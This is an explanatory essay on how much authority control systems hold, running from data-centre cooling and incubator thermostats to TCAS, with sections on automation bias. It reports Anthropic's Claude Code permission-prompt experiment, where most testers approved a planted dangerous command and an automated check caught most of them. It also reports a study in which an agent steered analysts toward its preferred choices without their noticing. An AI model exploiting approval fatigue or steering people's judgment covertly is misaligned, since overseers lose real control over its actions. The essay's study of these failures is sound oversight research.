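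The reported savings also need careful reading. Evans and Gao describe the cut in cooling energy as "up to" 40% in one place and as a consistent 40% in another. They also reported a 15% cut in the overhead part of power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. If the computers use 100 units and the whole building uses 120, PUE is 1.2 and the overhead is 0.2. A 15% cut in the overhead lowers PUE to 1.17. InfoQ reported a 15% cut in PUE itself, which would lower it to 1.02 in this example.

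For the 2018 system, Gamble and Gao reported an improvement of 12% at launch, rising to about 30% over nine months. The difference of ten percentage points from the earlier system can't be attributed to removing the operators' approval, because the 2018 figure measures the energy needed per ton of cooling against a historical baseline and comes from a different deployment. Google had also confined the new system to a narrower operating range for safety, accepting smaller savings.

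The reason for moving from recommendations to direct control supports the view that authority is a design choice. The operators suggested the change because applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, although they said the advice had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. The case isn't a controlled experiment, because Google also rebuilt the system between 2016 and 2018 and the software kept learning from new data.

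Both accounts are historical and should not be read as descriptions of how Google cools its data centres today. In *AI cooling optimization*, Uptime Intelligence (2026) called the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warned that published savings aren't always comparable and may be of little use in predicting what another operator would save.

DeepMind and Google later tested a similar algorithm in two commercial buildings with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) call the algorithm's outputs "recommendations" in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, but nobody had to accept them. Every five minutes, the building's control system received new settings, ran safety checks that could modify them, and passed them to the equipment. This too was therefore bounded autonomous action. The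 researchers measured the effect by alternating daily between the AI and the usual rules. Energy use was about 9% lower with the AI at a university's cooling plant and 13% lower at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the software in these buildings handed control back to the usual rules when it could find no safe action. The survey leaves Google's data-centre system out of its confirmed cases of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, because there is no public primary source. Whether the system used reinforcement learning wouldn't affect its classification, because a system's authority doesn't depend on how its developers trained it.

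### What keeps a capable system advisory?

A current Google system has considerable skill but cannot act directly on its conclusions. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which diagnoses broken machines in AI data centres. To find the faulty parts among the more than 100 replaceable ones in each machine, it combines stress-test results with a map of how the parts connect. More than 95% of the parts it flags are faulty (precision), and it finds more than 95% of the faulty parts (recall). The system then prescribes a repair, such as removing and reconnecting a component, and a technician carries it out.

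Having no means of acting on the equipment is the most reliable of the conditions that keep such a system advisory. Software cannot pull out a circuit board just because someone shares a password with it. This barrier is easier to lose in purely digital systems. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a service mesh, a layer of software that carries traffic between the parts of an online service. Its interfaces can both display and change traffic routes, so engineers have to keep read and write permissions separate.

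Software that can't act on equipment directly still isn't decision support if the person carrying out its instructions has no choice. Suppose a data centre required its technicians to perform every repair the software prescribed. Nobody would decide whether to make a particular repair, and the technicians would only carry it out. By the four-step test, the function would no longer be decision support, even though the technicians still made every change.

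To be free to refuse a system's advice, a person also needs another way to do the work. In Google's repair process, hand-written rules take over if the model's service fails, and expert technicians diagnose the machine themselves after too many unsuccessful rounds. Wen and colleagues present these as fallbacks for cases that the model can't resolve. They also preserve a way to work without the model, which a technician would need in order to reject its advice.

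The person also needs time and information. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) compares decisions in electricity, rail and air traffic. Air traffic planners can balance flights and controllers' workloads up to seven days ahead, so they have ample time to review the software's recommendations. A controller with two aircraft converging has much less time. For power grids, the paper describes a proposal by Marot and colleagues for an AI agent that alerts operators in advance when its confidence in a proposed action is low. The early alert gives operators time to study the problem before they have to act.

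Decision-support tools should also show alternatives. Leyli-abadi and colleagues identify GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission system operator (a company that runs a high-voltage grid) has deployed in its control room. The tool searches for several good solutions that differ from one another, then gives the control-room operator evidence for and against each. Choosing among several options, rather than accepting or rejecting a single recommendation, lets the operator apply knowledge that the software lacks, such as which substation has been unreliable this week. This is intended to keep operators from relying on the tool too much or too little, but only experiments can establish whether they weigh the evidence or take whichever option looks best at a glance.

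### Doesn't filtering the options already make the choice?

A system that filters and ranks the options has already shaped the choice, which is a serious objection to treating a highly capable system as mere decision support. The algorithm that Luo and colleagues tested evaluated 100,000 possible actions at a time, each a combination of 12 settings. If the same software only gave advice and showed an operator its best three, the operator could not realistically examine the other 99,997. Johnson and colleagues' question about who holds the power when a computer filters the options is especially relevant here. The better the software is, the less able the operator is to improve on its list, and the more sensible it seems to accept the top entry. A capable system may therefore have power over the outcome even if nobody grants it any authority.

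An AI system can have a strong influence on what people decide without having the authority to execute those decisions. Influence is how much the system's output changes people's decisions. Even if operators accept nearly all of the system's advice, it matters that somebody still has to act on an absurd proposal before it takes effect. It is therefore sensible to measure the system's influence and declare it alongside its authority, rather than use one label for both.

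One simple measure compares the choices that operators make with and without the tool:

influence = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of operators who choose option i with the tool, and qᵢ is the share who choose it without the tool. In an invented example, a grid company gives the same simulated fault to two similar groups of operators. Without the tool, 50% choose option A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. With it, the shares are 85%, 10% and 5%. The differences are 35, 20 and 15 percentage points, and half their sum is 35, so the tool changed at least 35% of the decisions. The true figure could be higher, because operators who switch from A to B cancel out those who switch from B to A.

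To isolate the effect of ranking, the company could display four equally good options in random order. If position had no effect, operators would choose the top one about 25% of the time. If they chose it 70% of the time, many of their choices would be due to the order.

A large influence isn't necessarily a fault, since useful advice should change decisions. Wen and colleagues randomly assigned machines to their model or to the older diagnostic rules. The model reduced average repair time by 18.3% for machines with Nvidia's H100 chips and by 16.1% for machines with Google's own TPU chips. The H100 result is much less certain, with a standard error of 7.6 percentage points against 2.6 for the TPUs. Both groups received automated diagnoses, so the trial compared two sources of automated advice. Even so, the model appreciably changed how long machines stayed out of service, although it can't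 move any components itself.

Measuring the software's influence only partly answers the objection. Comparing operators' choices with and without the software can't reveal a good option that it discarded and no unaided operator would have thought of. Agreement with the advice is also ambiguous, because operators may have checked it or simply deferred to it. Researchers who study over-reliance distinguish the two by deliberately including wrong advice. To test how the software filters options, a grid company could ask experienced operators whether any of a random sample of discarded options should have been shown.

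## Is a thermostat autonomous?

A thermostat is autonomous if the word means acting without anyone's approval, but not if it means working out what to do. Under the definitions used so far, it is automation because people fixed its rule in advance, but it is also bounded autonomous action because it turns a heater on or off without approval, within limits that people set. The thermostat in an infant incubator is a useful example because it is simple enough to explain in full but can still injure a baby.

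### How an incubator's thermostat works

Incubators can control the temperature of the air or of the baby's skin. To control skin temperature, a nurse attaches a probe to the baby and sets a target, and the incubator warms the air to keep the skin at that target. *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the IEC's international safety standard for incubators, defines a "baby controlled incubator" in much the same way, with the operator choosing the temperature.

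Suppose the target is 36.5 °C and the thermostat follows this rule, where T is the probe's reading:

T < 36.3 °C ⟹ heater on

T > 36.7 °C ⟹ heater off

36.3 °C ≤ T ≤ 36.7 °C ⟹ no change

If the baby's skin is at 36.6 °C with the heater off, the heater stays off until the skin cools below 36.3 °C. It then comes on and stays on until the reading passes 36.7 °C. The gap between the two thresholds stops the heater from switching on and off every few seconds. If a full cycle took 20 minutes, the heater would switch on or off 144 times a day without a nurse's approval.

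The thresholds are invented, but the target is realistic. In *Body temperature instability and respiratory morbidity*, a study of very small premature babies, staff set the skin temperature control between 36.5 and 37.2 °C. Real incubators may vary the heater's power instead of switching it on and off, but this doesn't affect who has authority. They are also less exact than the example. AAMI's *Infant incubators* (1997), a US standard, allows the displayed skin temperature to be wrong by up to 0.3 °C, which is more than the distance from the target to either threshold. If the controller used a reading with that error, the heater could still be on when the baby's skin was really at 37.0 °C.

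People who work with such a device may think that it only gives them information and not realise that it acts. *Applying Human Factors Engineering Methods for Risk Assessment of a Neonatal Incubator* describes a hospital unit where 43% of the incubators in use were in skin mode, which changes the air temperature. The nurses believed that this mode only monitored the baby's temperature and sounded an alarm if it changed. In a usability test, 14 of 15 volunteers said that skin mode showed the baby's temperature, and the other didn't know what it did. None of them connected it with changes in the air temperature. This is a small sample from one place.

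### What happens when the skin probe comes loose

The thermostat's rule makes sense only while the probe is measuring the baby's temperature. Suppose the probe comes off and slides against the incubator wall, which is cooler than the air inside because the room is cool. Suppose also that the air starts at 34 °C and warms by 0.1 °C a minute while the heater runs.

| Time after the probe slips | Air temperature | Probe reading | Thermostat | Independent cut-out |
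|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 34 °C | 31 °C | Turns the heater on | Does nothing |
| 30 minutes | 37 °C | 32 °C | Keeps the heater on | Does nothing |
| 60 minutes | 40 °C | 33 °C | Still calls for heat | Turns the heater off and sounds an alarm |

The thermostat hasn't malfunctioned. It is applying its rule correctly to a reading that no longer has anything to do with the baby.

The cut-out is a second control that responds to the air temperature, so a loose skin probe doesn't affect it. AAMI requires incubators to sound an alarm and turn off the heater at an air temperature no higher than 40 °C. If technicians can adjust this limit, the design must prevent them from raising it above 40 °C. Without a cut-out, the air in the example would keep warming until the incubator lost heat as fast as the heater supplied it.

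A cut-out at 40 °C limits the damage but doesn't keep the baby at a safe temperature. In one trial described in *Neonatal warming devices*, temperature control counted as a failure if the baby's armpit temperature was above 37.5 °C for more than 30 minutes. With the air at 37 °C and rising, the baby in the example could exceed that limit before the cut-out acted.

A loose probe may also hang in the warm air. Its reading then rises with the air temperature, and the thermostat ends up holding the air, rather than the baby, at about 36.5 °C. That is too warm for many babies but well below the cut-out's limit. AAMI also requires an alarm when the skin reading differs from the target by more than an amount the manufacturer chooses. This alarm would probably sound if the probe were against the wall, where its reading is at least 3.5 °C too low. If the probe were in the air, any alarm would stop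 as the air warmed and the display would show a reassuring 36.5 °C, so this slower failure could be harder to notice.

AAMI's 1997 standard requires an alarm if the probe fails electrically or someone connects it wrongly, but only recommends an indicator for a probe that has come off. It also requires manufacturers to warn users about poor attachment. Newer incubators may do better, but without an indicator, someone has to notice that the probe has come off. The nurses in the human-factors study took each baby's armpit temperature every three hours, but the air in the example reaches 40 °C in one hour.

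The cut-out is itself a sort of thermostat. It follows a fixed rule and acts without approval, but it can only turn the heater off. If its sensor read too high, it would do so while the baby still needed heat, and the baby would get cold.

### Automation or bounded autonomous action?

The incubator's thermostat is hard to label because the last step of the four-step test combines two questions: who approves the action each time, and who decided in advance what the response would be. The table below separates them for one action, changing the heat the baby receives.

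| | People fixed the response in advance | The system works out the response |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves each instance** | An alarm sounds at 37.5 °C, and a nurse decides whether to turn down the heat | An AI recommender proposes a new target, and a nurse accepts or rejects it |
| **Nobody approves each instance** | A thermostat switches the heater | An AI agent chooses a new target and applies it |

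Both systems in the top row are decision support, and the thermostat is automation. The agent takes autonomous action, which is bounded if people have limited the targets it can choose.

If the named action were making a noise, the alarm would be automation, because it sounds without needing anyone's approval. The noise also influenced staff in the human-factors study, who preferred air mode partly because it set off fewer alarms, although the manufacturer recommended skin mode with humidification to prevent overheating.

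It is clearer to call the thermostat automation and to state separately that it has execution authority over the heater. There is a reasonable case for calling it bounded autonomous action, because that would remind designers that a simple controller needs limits, a cut-out and a fallback, just as an AI agent does. But the term would then apply to almost every machine that can operate its own switch, and it would no longer distinguish a thermostat from an agent that sets its own targets.

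The boundary between the two columns is less sharp than it appears in the table. A neural network is also fixed once its developers stop training it, in that the same inputs can always produce the same output. A system's column depends on whether people chose its responses or only the machinery that produces them. The thermostat responds to four situations: too cold, too warm, and in between with the heater on or off. A programmable thermostat with a separate target for each hour of the week has 168 times as many, or 672, and an engineer could still check every one. A network that reads ten sensors, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ possible inputs. Its developers chose to install it, but nobody has chosen or seen most of its responses, so it belongs in the right-hand column.

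### Does autonomy require sophistication?

Many specialists reserve "autonomous" for machines that are much more sophisticated than a thermostat. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a common scale with three terms. "Automatic" machines have simple, mechanical responses, like a toaster or a mechanical thermostat. "Automated" machines follow more complex rules, like a programmable thermostat. "Autonomous" machines direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways that nobody could directly predict by inspecting their code. The example is the Nest, which learns its owner's preferences. The three thermostats get different labels even though they all switch the heating without approval.

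Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity as one of three independent dimensions of autonomy, alongside its relationship to the person in command and the type of task it performs. *Notes on autonomous agents from The Army of None*, an online extract from Scharre's later book, calls a thermostat "an autonomous system" when it discusses tasks and an automatic one when it discusses intelligence. Both labels are correct, provided the reader knows which dimension is meant.

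The UK Ministry of Defence's military doctrine of the 2010s set a stricter standard, requiring an autonomous system to be able to understand higher-level intent. A thermostat that holds 36.5 °C does not understand why a baby should be warm, so it would not meet this standard, and neither would most machines of that period.

Other definitions require a system to adapt. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) counts a system as autonomous only if it can pursue its goal in situations its designers never programmed it to handle, which excludes a factory robot that repeats the same weld thousands of times. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) similarly finds that definitions of AI agents tend to include the ability to work independently and adapt to changing conditions.

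These definitions reflect a difference in how easily systems can be tested and predicted. An engineer can feed the incubator's thermostat a reading of 36.2 °C, confirm that the heater comes on, and test the whole rule in an afternoon. A system that composes a new plan for each situation can't be tested this way. Testers have to sample its behaviour, and some of what it does in use will be new to them. The user may know the system's goal without being able to anticipate its steps, which Scharre regards as a drawback of the flexibility that makes it useful.

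Mayoral-Vilches also argues that the label matters in practice. Buyers who believe that a simple security scanner is autonomous may stop supervising it, although it can't handle anything outside its programming and attackers look for those gaps. The warning is plausible, but the paper supports it by analogy with robotics and doesn't measure how labels affect supervision.

The paper's main case is XBOW, an AI system that searches software for security flaws and topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where researchers report flaws for rewards. Its makers advertised it as fully autonomous, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches therefore concludes that it was only semi-autonomous. This argument, though, is about approval rather than the system's ability to adapt. The four-step test is more exact because it classifies each action separately. XBOW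 took autonomous action when it probed websites without approval for each attempt, but it provided decision support for submitting reports to HackerOne, since a person reviewed each report first.

Even the same researcher doesn't always use adaptation as the dividing line. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), a guide to an open-source set of security agents, uses "automation" for tasks that an AI performs independently on direct human instructions, and "agency" for systems that people configure to carry out future tasks by themselves. An AI agent that scans a network at someone's request is therefore automation under the guide's definition, however much it adapts during the scan.

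The larger problem with requiring sophistication is that simple functions can also do serious harm without human direction. Scharre and Horowitz compare a toaster with a landmine. Both work by simple mechanical switches and, once activated, act without a human in the loop, but they differ in their task and therefore in their risk. The incubator's thermostat follows a three-line rule and can overheat a baby. The flight-control rule that contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX wasn't sophisticated either. A safety review that covered only systems that learn or understand intentions would miss all of these.

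A definition based on understanding could also exclude a weapon that finds and attacks targets by matching radar signals, since it can do this without understanding a commander's purpose. The US definition avoids this problem by covering any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

Labels based on sophistication are also unstable. Scharre observes that people tend to call a machine autonomous until they understand how it works, and then call it automated. The 2015 paper used self-driving cars as an example of automated systems, but the later book uses one to explain autonomous systems. A nurse's growing familiarity with an incubator doesn't change what its heater can do, so it shouldn't change the description of its authority.

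Standards for incubators use a different criterion, which is whether the control loop runs through the baby's body. The controller's rule can be as simple as a thermostat's. A separate standard covers equipment that controls treatment using measurements of the patient. IEC's 2020 edition of the incubator standard excluded it, but CENELEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), the European version of an amendment to that edition, applies it to baby-controlled incubators if the baby's core or body temperature substantially influences the measurement.

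### What if the thermostat learns its own schedule?

A learning thermostat changes its settings as well as following them. In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026), a computer scientist mainly concerned with software such as databases, makes this ability the basis of autonomy. Tan distinguishes revision authority from occupancy, which means executing a decision, and writes, "Occupancy without revision authority is not autonomy". On this view, an ordinary thermostat has no autonomy, because it executes the decision to turn on the heater but can't revise anything.

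Tan divides a system's decisions into four levels under an overall purpose. Each level sets the choices available at the level below. The table applies this scheme to two home thermostats.

| Level | Example | Ordinary thermostat | Learning thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the house comfortable without wasting fuel | People | People |
| Design | Which sensors to use, and which limits the system must never exceed | Engineers | Engineers |
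| Implementation | The program that turns readings into heating | Engineers | Engineers |
| Policy | The target for 6 a.m. on Mondays | The owner | The thermostat, from the owner's habits |
| Runtime | Turn on the heater now | The thermostat | The thermostat |

The two thermostats differ in one row of the table. Tan calls a system self-tuning if an AI process can revise its policy, self-rewriting if it can also replace the implementation, and self-architecting if it can change the design. A thermostat that learns its schedule is self-tuning. It would be self-rewriting if it wrote itself a new program, such as one that used weather forecasts, and started running it. Tan describes self-architecting systems as an aspiration. Tan has no grade for the runtime level, because an action such as turning on the heater at 6:02 is over as soon as it happens and can't be revised.

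Each grade also has a weak form, in which the AI can make the revision but a person or a timetable has to start it. A thermostat that relearned its schedule only when the owner pressed a button would be weakly self-tuning.

Self-tuning has a characteristic failure, which Tan calls saturation. Suppose the thermostat can store only a weekly schedule, but its owner works shifts that repeat every nine days. No weekly schedule fits, so the thermostat will keep adjusting its targets and getting them wrong, and its program has no way to detect that the weekly format is the problem. Tan therefore requires self-rewriting systems to have a detector for when tuning has stopped working and a tested fallback that doesn't use AI. Every new program must also pass a verification procedure.

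Revision authority is a useful addition, but it can't replace the question of who approves each action. By Tan's measure, a driverless car on the road has no autonomy, because it runs frozen software. The autonomy belongs to the maintenance process, which collects data and develops, tests and releases new software. That measure may suit an engineer deciding how a fleet should evolve, but the danger to a pedestrian depends on what the car does today, whether or not it can rewrite its own software. The scheme is also only a proposal, and its boundaries partly depend on convention. Tan acknowledges that a threshold in a settings file belongs to policy, while the same threshold written into the program belongs to implementation. Moving the threshold from one file to the other could therefore change a thermostat's grade without changing how it heats the house.

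In the terms used here, the learning thermostat combines autonomous action with automation. Choosing the target temperature for 6 a.m. is autonomous action, because the device selects it from the owner's habits and applies it without approval. Switching the heater to hold that target is still automation. If the owner read the finished schedule, approved it and turned learning off, choosing the target would become automation too, even if the schedule stayed the same, because a person would have settled the rule.

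Not every surprise from a Nest thermostat comes from its ability to learn. The evening before returning from a summer holiday, Scharre set the house to 70 °F (21 °C) online, but the family came home to 84 °F (29 °C). A sensor in the hallway had detected no movement, so the thermostat had reverted to its energy-saving setting for an empty house, a feature Scharre had forgotten to turn off. Scharre presents the episode as an example of how smarter machines become harder to anticipate, but the feature was a fixed rule that a much simpler thermostat could have had. The result surprised Scharre because the rule had the authority to override an explicit instruction.

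AAMI's incubator standard divides revision authority among several people, although it doesn't use the term. Nurses must be able to choose skin targets from 35 to 37.5 °C. A design may allow targets up to 38 °C, but only through an override. Manufacturers decide how far the skin reading may differ from the target before an alarm sounds. The standard also guards against accidental revision by requiring that a power cut of five minutes or less not change the target or the mode.

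An incubator that learned its own skin temperature targets would take over part of the nurse's role. Its designers could limit the targets to between 35 and 37.5 °C and, following Tan, have the incubator fall back on the last target a nurse set. This would protect the baby from a badly learned target, but not from a loose probe, because both targets rely on the same probe reading. If the probe came loose, the baby would still depend on the cut-out, which measures the air temperature separately.

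## When does a person's approval stop being a decision?

A person's approval stops being a decision when they would have approved whatever the machine proposed. If bad proposals get through as easily as good ones, the machine has effective authority over the outcome, even if the documents give that authority to a person. This can happen when the person is free to refuse and the software, unlike the infusion pump with a timeout, cannot proceed without approval.

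One way to measure this is to compare how often a reviewer rejects bad proposals with how often they reject good ones:

D = P(reject | bad) − P(reject | good)

In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 changes to patients' drug doses, and 30 of them are wrong. One pharmacist reads every proposal and rejects exactly those 30. Another barely looks and rejects 30 at random, which on average catches about one wrong dose. Both approved 97% of the proposals, but D is 1 for the first pharmacist and 0 for the second, whose answer doesn't depend on whether the dose is right. A high approval rate therefore isn't enough to show that somebody has stopped deciding.

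### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, which means acting on wrong advice, and errors of omission, which means failing to act because the machine raised no warning. A nurse who turns up an incubator's heat on the software's advice, without checking that the baby is cold, may make an error of commission. A nurse who skips the armpit reading because no alarm has sounded may make an error of omission if the skin probe has come loose and the display still shows 36.5 °C. An approval step can guard only against errors of commission, because a person can't reject a proposal the machine never made.

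Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested how pilots respond to wrong advice about ice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing the icing problem, and one had a command display showing what to do about it.

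In Sarter and Schroeder's study of in-flight icing, status and command displays both helped pilots when they were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Both displays were decision support, since the pilots still flew the aircraft. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The groups had only nine pilots each, but the design is stronger than that of many later studies because the unaided group made it possible to show that inaccurate advice can leave pilots worse off than no advice.

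A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for a similar pattern across 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the designs by how much they automated and by how well people performed, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If three designs have the same order in both rankings, τ is 1. If one of the three pairs is reversed, τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. τ averaged 0.51 for performance while the automation worked and −0.34 for performance after it failed and people had to take over. More automation therefore tended to improve performance during normal operation but worsen it after a failure.

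The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped to select the action. In these experiments, τ was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Both kinds of automation are decision support, well short of giving the machine authority to act. The −0.90 is less certain than it looks, because it appears to rest on only two of the six experiments. Rankings also show the direction of an effect but not its size, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about predicting behaviour in complex systems apply here too, because they believe such systems differ from simple ones in kind, not only in degree.

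Doctors are vulnerable to automation bias too, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions in which the researchers had inserted errors in three cases.

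Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so many evidently chose to look at the advice and were then misled by it. Unlike the icing experiment, the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

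People also make the opposite mistake and reject good proposals. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They frequently overrode the tool when it was confident. Rejecting a lot of proposals doesn't necessarily make someone a good reviewer, so D subtracts the good proposals that a person turns down.

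### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest test of an approval step comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it needs the user's permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

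Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. As with the two pharmacists, the figure is ambiguous, because most commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

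Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that allows or blocks an agent's action without asking the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals are enough to calculate how the two kinds of check overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
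| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to auto mode would have caught six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The 5% figure rests on only six commands, but the difference suggests that people were least useful when auto mode most needed their help.

Repetition made testers less likely to reject dangerous commands, with the rejection rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at a similar rate, D fell from about 0.14 to 0.02, barely different from what it would be if they hadn't read the prompts. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two groups of people.

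Data from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because an AI model graded the harm.

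Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it also reports that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. The announcement doesn't give the rate at which auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so D can't be calculated for the automated check. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, because one customer, the payroll company Gusto, found blocks in about 10% of sessions.

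In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. That moved most of the agent's commands from decision support to bounded autonomous action, because a person no longer approves each one. After three blocked commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

### What can a coding tool show about a control room?

The Claude Code experiment can show how an approval step fails, but not how often control room operators would miss a dangerous proposal. Chemical plant operators may also see long runs of sensible recommendations with a rare bad one among them, all in the same format, so it is reasonable to expect their attention to decline too.

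The rate could be quite different for plant operators, however. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and mistakes had no consequences for them. Plant operators have specialised training, know the equipment, can check a recommendation against other instruments, and may be hurt if they get it wrong. On the other hand, a night shift lasts longer than a coding session, and an operator who has followed good advice for five years has far more reason to trust it than a tester after 50 prompts.

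The automated check may not transfer either. A knowledgeable reader can often tell from a command's text that it is dangerous, such as one that deletes a whole database. Whether it is dangerous to open a valve depends on the pressure and contents of the pipe at that moment, and the check would have to rely on sensors that might be wrong. An 89% success rate would also be unacceptable in many plants, because escaped toxic gas can't be recovered the way deleted files can be restored from a backup. Anthropic itself recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers.

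A plant could run its own version of the experiment in a training simulator. It would insert one wrong recommendation after five correct ones for some crews and after 50 for others, then compare what share of each group noticed.

### What if none of the options is wrong?

Many expert decisions have several defensible answers, so a reviewer who only looks for errors won't find any. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The full study, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption with 50 professional analysts.

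The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, estimating whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They had to make four choices with two reasonable options each, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data were clearly against it.

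A coin toss determined which of the two options the agent favoured, and people chose that option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose a given option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other (86% against 14%). By this estimate, at least 72% of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

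When justifying their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. A hospital or company that asked its experts whether they had made up their own minds would therefore learn little from the answers.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. This helps explain the result, since many participants probably had no opinion yet to abandon. But even when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

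The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation, whether to expand the programme or end it, was smaller and not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of these recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The person who signs a report can therefore be free to choose its conclusion after the agent has already decided most of what leads to it.

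This was a single task with made-up data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject. The agent also had instructions to take a side. Agents without such instructions aren't neutral either. In a separate test, an agent left to itself made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts used it, many might reach the same conclusions for reasons none of them had examined.

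### TCAS, advice that pilots must follow

Airline pilots aren't supposed to weigh up one kind of advice, the resolution advisory. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) monitors nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems imminent, issues this instruction to climb or descend.

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. About once a second, it sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the change in distance gives the closing speed. TCAS then estimates how long the aircraft have until they are closest:

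time left ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Suppose two airliners are flying straight at each other at the same height, each at 450 knots. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile a second. At cruising altitude, TCAS warns the pilots about the other aircraft roughly 48 seconds before the two would meet, when they are 12 nautical miles apart. It issues a resolution advisory at about 35 seconds, or 8.75 nautical miles.

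To choose an advisory, TCAS projects the effect of a climb and of a descent by its own aircraft, and normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that should give enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. An ordinary first advisory calls for 1,500 feet a minute and assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds. In the remaining 30 seconds, each aircraft climbs or descends a little under 750 feet, so they pass almost 1,500 feet apart.

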